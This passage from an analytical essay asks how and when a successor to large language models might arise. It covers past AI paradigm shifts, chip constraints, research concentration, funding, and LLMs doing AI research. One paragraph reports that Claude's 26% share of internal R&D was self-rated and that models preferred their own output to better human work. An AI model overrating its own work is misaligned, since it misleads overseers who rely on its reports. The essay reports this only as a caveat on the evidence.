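The missing training method was backpropagation, which today's networks still use. It follows the slope of the error, so it needs units that respond smoothly. A perceptron's units switch abruptly from off to on, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, and the slope of the error is then zero.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a version of backpropagation in the early 1970s. By his account, he told Minsky that it overcame the limits described in *Perceptrons*, and Minsky replied that it wasn't promising. His thesis committee thought a simple version for neural networks was too slight for a doctorate. Werbos instead applied the method to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis. In 1981, he tried again to get support for using it in neural networks, without success.

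Minsky remembered the meeting when Olazaran interviewed him years later. He said that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Slow, expensive computers can explain the lack of useful applications, but not the lack of a demonstration. A network with nine adjustable numbers can solve the two-input problem. If each of the four examples took 100 arithmetic operations, 100,000 repetitions would take 40 million operations, which one of the fastest computers of the time could do in about a minute. There was no demonstration partly because nobody was willing to support the experiment.

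In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar techniques by 1985, and Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had never heard of Werbos. Interest grew quickly. A neural network meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in April 1986 had 160. The first big international conference, in June 1987, attracted 1,500 people, and its successor in 1988 attracted 2,200. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks in the early 1960s, heard a speaker at the 1986 meeting mention his old work and had to introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

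The growth came partly from backpropagation and partly from many physicists' interest in a different type of network. Most government money came afterwards. A DARPA study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved only $33 million over 28 months.

The revival also faded during the 1990s and 2000s, when most researchers in image recognition preferred other methods. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later wrote that their colleagues had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012, a remark quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

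### The ImageNet contest

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of an image. Kunihiko Fukushima described such a network in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Ordinary photographs are much harder to interpret, because they contain thousands of kinds of object in many positions and kinds of light.

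The ImageNet collection, with more than 14 million photographs, eventually supplied enough examples. Its creators paid people online to label them. From 2010, an annual contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training images and asked for five guesses at the main object in each test image, out of 1,000 categories. An image counted as an error only if all five guesses were wrong. The figures below come mainly from the organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

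| Year | Lowest error | Entries using deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | 16.4% | One, the winner |
| 2013 | 11.7% | The vast majority |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Almost all |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. It beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving. By 2015 the best error was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% error of a trained person, and by 2017 it was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired this part of the contest.

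Newcomers partly explain the rapid switch. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, so many of the neural networks came from people who had no older system to abandon. Most university groups could also afford to switch, since Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The switch took slightly longer in object detection, which requires finding every object in a picture. The 2013 winner there still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores.

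Better training techniques helped AlexNet, but its basic method was more than 20 years old. The main things missing in 1989 were a large set of labelled photographs and affordable chips that could process them.

### The transformer

The transformer produced a convincing result as soon as it was introduced, in a 2017 Google paper. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for the best earlier system. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Unlike recurrent networks, the transformer could process a whole training text at once, which suited the chips that laboratories already owned.

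OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October. BERT raised the best overall score on GLUE, a shared set of language tests, by more than seven points. By the end of 2019, Google was using BERT in its search engine, and most leading language systems were transformers. Transformers spread to image recognition in the early 2020s. Scott Alexander's figure of five years, from the transformer to ChatGPT, is longer because it ends with a commercial success rather than adoption by researchers.

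### Comparing the lags

| Change | Idea | Convincing result | Wide adoption | Idea to result | Result to adoption | Main missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | 1956 | 1956 | 1965 | 0 years | 9 years | Funding and access to computers |
| Backpropagation | 1974 | 1986 | 1988 | 12 years | 2 years | Support for a demonstration, cheaper computing |
| Deep learning for images | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 23 years | 2 years | Labelled photographs, graphics processors |
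| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 0 years | 2 years | Very little |

The average time from idea to wide adoption is 12.5 years, but it depends heavily on what counts as the idea. Counting from Fukushima's design would make the lag for image recognition 34 years instead of 25. Attention, the transformer's central component, first appeared in a translation system in 2014, and counting from then would make the transformer's lag five years instead of two. The time from a convincing result to wide adoption depends less on this choice, though it still requires a judgement about when adoption became wide.

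A shared test helped in 2012 and 2017 because competitors could see how much better the new method was. The change in the 1960s had no such test and took longest to spread. Backpropagation spread quickly without a decisive contest, but image recognition researchers later abandoned neural networks until a contest brought them back.

This suggests that once a successor clearly outperforms LLMs, researchers could switch to it within a few years. The idea behind it might already be published, since two of the four earlier ideas had been in print for over a decade before anyone produced a convincing result. It is much harder to predict how long a successor would take to produce such a result. A method that runs well on existing chips, as the transformer did, might need very little time. Rich Sutton's Oak agent might need much longer, because it has to gather its own experience and no one has yet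 built the whole design. Reproducing the result would also cost far more than two gaming cards if it required a model as large as today's LLMs.

### When governments chose the approach

In all four cases, researchers had at least a promising method before most of the field changed approach. Governments have also tried setting a goal first and then paying researchers to develop a method. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry did this in April 1982 with the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge.

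The project based its software on logic. Such a program can take the rule "every professor is a member of staff" and the fact "Reed is a professor", and derive that Reed is a member of staff. Real problems can involve huge numbers of possible steps, so the project planned to have many processors explore them at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. In the 1991 financial year, the project's central institute had 90 researchers, and partner companies supplied another 500 people.

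Much of the engineering worked. The institute, ICOT, reports that it built machines with up to 512 processors and that a theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, close to the ideal. But the main software ran only on these special machines, while ordinary computers kept getting faster. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that a government review concluded the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. After the main project ended in March 1993, a much smaller team spent two years adapting the software to ordinary computers and giving it away.

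*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defends the Fifth Generation project as basic research that was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Tick, who had worked at the project's institute, thought its subtler success was training a generation of computer scientists (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). Both points are reasonable, but logic programming still didn't become the main approach to AI research. The planners had committed to it four years before the 1986 backpropagation paper. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, argued that Japan's persistence had become a liability because the computer industry had gone in another direction. Partly in response to Japan, the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion on its own ten-year programme, which also fell well short of machine intelligence.

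The European Union's Human Brain Project began in October 2013. Its original proposal aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", and its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The EU and its partners promised €1 billion. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. An assessment for the European Commission attributes the whole €607 million to the EU, but the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* confirms that the total includes partners' contributions.

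The project was in trouble within a year. Its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. In early 2015 the board dissolved the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. When the project ended in September 2023, about 500 scientists had taken part, but nobody had simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist in the project, complained that he saw "bits of the brain" rather than the brain. The scientists had mapped around 200 brain regions, built EBRAINS, an online platform of data and software, and developed personalised brain models that surgeons were testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients.

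The Human Brain Project is weaker evidence about AI than its name suggests. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) note that the original proposal didn't mention AI. They praise some of the later work on brain-inspired learning but call it "quite fragmented", with little direct effect on applications. Most of the money paid for data, simulations and infrastructure, so the project hardly tested whether a focused search could find the learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects to exist. It does support his admission that nobody understands the cortex yet, even after a decade of well-funded work.

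Public money can change a field, although these two projects might suggest otherwise. ARPA helped make symbolic AI dominant for about two decades, although that approach didn't lead to general AI. ImageNet was also a deliberate investment, but its creators paid for data and a common test and let the competitors choose their methods. A government funding a search for a successor to LLMs could do the same instead of putting all its money into one design.

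### The ideas missing from the table

The table of lags includes only ideas that succeeded, which makes success look more likely than it is. Suppose researchers publish 20 new learning methods in one year, and one becomes dominant 25 years later. The table would list that method with a lag of 25 years and omit the other 19. Someone picking one of the 20 at random at the start would have had a 5% chance of choosing the right one.

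Leaving out ideas that haven't succeeded also makes the waits look too short, because some of them may still succeed. IDBD, Sutton's 1992 method for setting step sizes, has gone 34 years without wide adoption, longer than any lag in the table. Hebb's rule, which Dragon Hatchling uses, dates from 1949.

These four cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. AlexNet and the transformer both depended on backpropagation, so the last three changes belong to a single line of development. Only backpropagation changed how neural networks learn, which is the kind of change Sutton wants, so it is the one precedent for estimating how long a new learning rule would take to spread. It took 14 years counting from Werbos's thesis, or 30 counting from the perceptron.

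## Could money, chips and researchers shift to a new approach?

Developers would have to test a successor to LLMs at a much larger scale than AlexNet, but most of the chips, money and researchers they would need are now devoted to one kind of network. How easily these could shift depends partly on whether the new method runs well on the chips companies have already bought.

### The hardware lottery

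The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is a 2012 system that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors (GPUs). Companies had designed GPUs for video games, and neural networks happened to need the same kind of arithmetic.

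GPUs are best at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that developers now use much the same transformer architecture for text, images and sound. It adds that moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it, so a design that reuses its data has an advantage even if another design fits the problem better.

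Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second but can fetch only about 1.7 trillion weights a second from its memory. Each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip has to use every weight about 300 times per fetch to run at full speed. Providers achieve this by serving hundreds of users at once with the same weights. A model that learns separately from every user loses this advantage because its weights differ from user to user.

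For a model with 7 billion weights, the chip takes about 4 milliseconds to fetch them all, and in that time it can produce the next piece of text for 300 users. If each user had a different version of the model, the chip would have to fetch 300 sets of weights, and the same output would take about 1.25 seconds. Those 300 sets would also fill the memory of more than 50 chips. The streaming agents that Rich Sutton favours have a related problem, because each update depends on the one before, so the chip can't do hundreds of them together.

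Doc-to-LoRA avoids most of this cost because its users would still share the large table of weights and differ only in the small additions. It therefore suits today's chips better than methods that change the whole network, regardless of which learns better.

Sparse networks, in which most connections are absent or inactive, also run badly. Suppose 90% of a network's weights are zero, so that it needs only a tenth of the usual arithmetic. A chip that multiplies in blocks of 16 by 16 can skip a block only if all 256 weights in it are zero. If the zeros are scattered at random, the chance of that is 0.9²⁵⁶, about two in a trillion, so the chip does nearly all the usual arithmetic anyway. This is a problem for Steven Byrnes's estimate that one graphics card could run human-level AI, because he counts an operation only when a connection in the brain carries a signal.

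Hooker's example of a recent approach that lost out is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2017. It groups units to record an object's parts and their arrangement. Its operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on chips made for large multiplications.

Chipmakers can adapt their designs to new methods. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four, which at best doubles the speed and works only for that regular pattern. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Advanced chips cost more now, but a company that spends $200 billion a year could still easily afford to develop one. The bigger problem is that nobody will pay for a chip to suit a new method until the method looks promising, which may not happen without the chip. Computer Architecture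 Today, a blog by chip researchers, calls an idea that doesn't suit current chips "at best a high-risk long shot".

People trying to replace the transformer seem to accept this constraint. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation with Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, to build models that keep learning. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports Anil's view that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. Those chips suit its approach reasonably well, because an agent can practise in thousands of simulated worlds at once. They are much less suited to Oak Lab's plan for a mind that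 learns from a single stream of experience on 20 watts.

### How narrow has AI research become?

A successful method can also crowd out other research. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) made the first large attempt to measure this in *A narrowing of AI research?* They sorted the AI papers in a collection of 1.84 million preprints into several hundred topics and calculated how diverse the topics were each year. One of their measures squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the results, so a higher score means that research is more concentrated. Four topics with 25% of the papers each would score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each would score 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

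On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Deep learning therefore broadened the field at first, probably because it opened up new problems in vision and language. Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure in the study. The narrowest institutions included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, though estimates for single institutions were very uncertain.

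The newest figures suggest that the range of research topics has gone from stagnating to narrowing, at least across computer science as a whole. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how unequally papers used keywords, on a scale from 0 (every keyword is equally common) to 1 (a single keyword accounts for everything). The figure was flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. When researchers moved between AI, systems and theory, 54% of the moves were into AI.

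These numbers are stronger evidence that computer scientists are moving into AI than that AI researchers are abandoning alternative approaches. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds 45 AI topics rising, 71 stable and 34 declining. The stable topics include search and genetic algorithms, neither of which depends on LLMs.

Growth complicates the picture further. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences:

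| Year | All papers | Papers with "language model" among their keywords | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Fewer than 340 | About 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | About 11,200 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | About 16,100 |

Language models took a much larger share of papers, but the number of other papers nearly doubled in three years. Some of those must concern LLMs without using the keyword, so the true growth in other research was smaller. Even so, a fall in the share of alternative research doesn't mean that fewer people are doing it. The field is probably large enough if a successor needs only a few hundred people to keep working on an unfashionable idea, as neural networks did before 2012. There is more reason to worry if a successor needs reviewers and funders who can recognise a good unfamiliar idea. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgements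 fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

### What a university can test

Most academic researchers have enough computing power to try an idea but not to scale it up. In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also reports a median of four GPUs for accepted papers on large general-purpose models, though a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that the share of language research papers reporting only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, but only 11.7% reported nine or more.

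Training the largest model from TTT-E2E, a test-time training method, on four GPUs would take longer than the average project in the 2025 study. The model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per piece, an ordinary transformer of that size needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, the most common kind in recent language papers, would take about ten weeks at a realistic 40% of their top speed. TTT-E2E trained 3.4 times more slowly, so it would take nearly eight months, compared with about five for the average project.

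A university group could test a new learning rule on a model of a few hundred million weights, but it would struggle to show that any advantage lasts in larger models. It would have to persuade a company to run the larger tests. The United Nations University reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

Public funding isn't closing this gap. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady, and that the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%. Fewer, larger grants tend to help established groups. However, the foundation's pilot scheme for sharing AI computing resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

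### Four days of spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Investors have put much less into companies looking for new methods.

| Organisation | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion in one year | October 2026 forecast |
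| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion in total | April 2025 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | First half of 2026 |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |
| Emulate | Up to $700 million, still under discussion | September 2026 |

Dina (2026) reports that Emulate, a world-model company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, is in talks to raise $700 million. Even if we assume $1 billion each for Core Automation, Ndea and Oak Lab, the smaller companies' total would be about $9 billion, which the four large companies spend in four or five days.

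This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research. The $720 billion to $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses, and many of the new data centres will run products for customers. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has argued for this reason that his company's research budget is closer to its rivals' than the totals suggest. The large companies also pay for work on alternatives, such as Hope, which Google researchers developed, and V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained.

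The smaller companies are rich by historical standards. Ineffable, with no product or revenue, raised more in a single round than either Japan's Fifth Generation project or the Human Brain Project spent in a decade, before adjusting for inflation. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026) reports that investors first put in $11 million at a valuation of $55 million, then about a month later put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. One investor who turned Silver down complained that Silver had brought no slides and raised more questions than he answered. Some funds that had missed OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to pay the higher price for a chance at the next success.

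So a famous researcher with an unproven alternative could raise a lot of money in early 2026. Researchers moved too. Six people, some of them from Google DeepMind, joined Ineffable as "cofounders" in September (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Less famous people have fewer options, but a fund that LeCun has joined invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). At $3 an hour per chip, $5 million would rent about 190 chips for a year, far more than a typical academic can use.

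### Would the laboratories switch within months?

Scott Alexander thinks the present imbalance matters little. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that leading laboratories won't risk much on a new approach while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have. He expects progress to then continue from where it stopped, because the data centres will already be there.

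Parts of the case for a shift are well supported. Many new approaches have been proposed, several by researchers at the large companies, and AI researchers change direction quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban found that major topics often stay marginal for years, then surge within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

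The opposing argument is that spending on scaling doesn't supply the missing science, some of which dates back decades. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and Sutton published his method for setting step sizes in 1992. According to 机器之心, Core Automation's founders say researchers still have no simple, reliable way for a model to learn after release. Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to supply the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought general AI might arrive in 2025. He changed his mind after watching models improve on tests without becoming equally reliable in real work. He and Anil left two of the richest AI companies to look for a new architecture, which is some evidence that those companies weren't giving the search enough support.

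Trying a proposal takes months, but making it work may take much longer. Suppose the laboratories have 20 proposals, each with a 5% chance of success at full scale. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the proposals may share a weakness, such as an inability to generalize correctly from a single correction. They could then all fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be much closer to 5%.

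An old, neglected idea can still succeed, since backpropagation was also old by the time computers made it useful for photographs. The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum hoped for a similar outcome for his own work, "but it might take another couple decades", in an interview that Klinger and colleagues quote. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could test whether a neglected method needs only more computing power, but it couldn't test the parts of Oak for which Sutton has no specific proposal.

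Alexander's argument also depends on a clear signal to switch. Scaling might instead keep making models better at programming and mathematics while they remain poor at learning on the job. Companies would then keep earning money from LLMs, with no obvious time to switch. Klinger and colleagues describe a similar problem in economic models, where researchers invest too much in a dominant technology because whoever keeps the alternatives alive bears the cost while everyone benefits.

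Lu and colleagues go further and argue that concentration depletes the ideas from which a successor would be built. They count a noun as an idea once at least ten papers a year have used it for two years. After AlexNet and after the transformer, the number of active ideas grew and then fell below its expected ceiling, more steeply the second time. This evidence is suggestive, but nouns are a crude measure, and researchers can still find an idea in older papers after it disappears from new ones.

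Funders also can't simply pick the winning approach early. Khanbayov and Kurban designed a way to predict which research topics will surge, based on how their papers grow in number and spread between conferences. When they tested it on later data, 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of topics in general. Most of the topics it flags for 2026 to 2028 extend LLMs, such as longer reasoning and AI agents, but it also flags world models.

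A switch within "a few months" is therefore believable for a method that fits existing chips and can start from a finished LLM, such as an improved TTT-E2E. A new learning rule that needed training from scratch would probably take years, and one that also needed its own chips would take two or three more. These delays would still leave plenty of time before 2056, but finding a missing idea could take all of it.

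### When AI shares fall

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The four large companies made their forecasts just before the steepest falls. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft had already cut its planned spending by $5 billion because deliveries were late, not because demand was weak.

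A long downturn could help alternative research by making chips cheaper to rent and researchers easier to hire. A company with $1.1 billion that rents 20,000 chips at $3 an hour each would spend about $526 million a year, so its money would last about two years if it paid for nothing else. If a crash halved the rental price after the company had raised its money, the money would last about four years.

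A company that still has to raise money is in a worse position because it has no sales to fund its work. Huxiu reports that large technology companies are among the investors least concerned about price, and that their investments often come with chips or cloud services. Those companies would have less to invest after a crash. Most of the money in LeCun's fund comes from people in the AI industry, whose wealth probably rises and falls with the same shares. Investors could also become less patient and prefer an LLM business with customers to an experiment that might take ten years.

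Funding has continued so far. On 8 December 2026, after the fall, Nichols (2026) reported new backing for Oak Lab in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*. One deal is weak evidence, especially as the investors may have agreed to it before the fall.

Government grants depend less on share prices, and some are going to alternatives. In June 2026 the British research funder UKRI announced £60 million, about what the four large companies spend every hour, for two university-led laboratories. One of them will look for ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power.

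## Could AI systems discover the replacement themselves?

The search for a successor to LLMs would depend less on hiring researchers if LLMs could do much of the research. An LLM doesn't have to be general AI to help invent it. Suppose no LLM can ever learn a new job over several months, but LLMs become excellent at designing and running machine-learning experiments. They might find a learning method without this limitation, and a system that used it could do the jobs they can't. On this argument, a weakness in today's models delays general AI only if it also keeps them from doing AI research.

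### How much AI research do LLMs do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that at AL4, which is roughly what "led" means, the AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person only supervises. For example, an engineer might ask Claude why a training run has slowed down, and Claude might read the logs, test several explanations and fix the fault before the engineer checks the result. The engineer would still have to notice the problem and decide it was worth fixing. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work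 Anthropic measured.

To make the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The 26% is therefore Claude's rating of itself, which is a reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in Epoch AI's tests that models preferred their own output to better human work. However, a constant bias couldn't easily explain such a steep rise.

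AI's share of the work also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. METR spent 11 weeks looking into this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. By those estimates, if the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2 and would have been 1.2 without AI.

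The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had already said that public knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

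*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR experiment, avoids some of these problems. It randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger.

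Speeding up researchers' work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because they also wait for computers. Suppose a project takes ten days, six of them spent on thinking and programming and four on training runs. If AI makes the thinking and programming five times faster, the project takes 5.2 days, a little over half the time. Even if the thinking and programming took no time at all, the project would take four days. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to become about five times faster to double overall progress. An estimate by Anthropic implied closer to 40 times.

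Almost all of this evidence is about improving LLMs. A company could improve its LLMs twice as fast without getting any closer to a new learning rule.

### What the Riemann hypothesis required

Mathematics gives a better idea of whether LLMs can help find something that has long eluded people. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes used it as an example of a problem that money might not solve. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it within about a year and a half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, says that people had chosen such a proof as a warning sign long beforehand (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that AI merely solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky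 adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

Alpöge contributed a great deal to the proof. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier mathematical setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that the two worked together for months, and doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone. He also notes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons about mathematics from the proof, which runs to about 250,000 pages.

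Marcus is right that the result doesn't make Claude general AI. But LLMs could help people discover a successor to today's neural networks. If one gifted researcher working with a model can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for 167 years, another might find a better learning algorithm the same way.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Riemann had already stated exactly what to prove, whereas nobody has stated exactly what a better learning algorithm must do. Second, the proof is in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so Claude can quickly detect a failed attempt and try another, even after hundreds of failures.

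### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel used to doubt that LLMs could overcome their lack of continual learning, which he saw as a bottleneck. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the algorithm for general AI, after people had failed for decades. Eleven months later, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

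METR's findings and Anthropic's 26% influenced Patel, but his argument centres on mathematics. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel says it took 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite lesson, that models solved a problem this hard without those abilities.

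Patel thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, so a proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and doesn't need a theory of why it works. He thinks past progress in AI came largely from persistence and from combining known ideas, which current models do well. His main example is the transformer. Attention was known before 2017, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

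This argument is convincing for the transformer, which kept backpropagation and ran well on existing chips, but less so for the kind of change Rich Sutton or Byrnes wants. Combining known ideas won't be enough if a necessary idea is missing. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

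### The cost of checking a learning algorithm

A listener, Cindy Wu, raised the more practical objection that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by suggesting measures that would suit any approach, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game test would help in the search for a continual learner because it directly rewards fast learning and doesn't require the system to be an LLM.

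But the measurement can be very expensive. The figures below assume that a chip costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Test of one idea | Cost | Cost for 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, 40 chip-hours | $120 | $120,000 |
| A model like the largest TTT-E2E | About $70,000 | About $70 million |
| A leading LLM | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A laboratory could try 1,000 ideas in small experiments, build ten medium-sized models and train one large one. But the small experiments might lead it to reject the right idea or promote the wrong one. Tests on short passages, for example, would have missed the weakness of LSTMs. Methods that start out behind LLMs, as Khurram Javed expects his to, might be rejected in the first round.

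Some ideas also take time to evaluate. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value took as long as a century to confirm. A learning algorithm shouldn't take that long, but a system meant to improve at a job for six months needs a long trial. Simulation can shorten the trial if a computer can simulate the job well.

Models are already good at choosing small experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data, to models and 24 human experts. The models and experts only chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same programming agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much of that time each needed to reach a given score, so a model that matched the expert's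 40-hour result in 20 hours would get a multiplier of 2.

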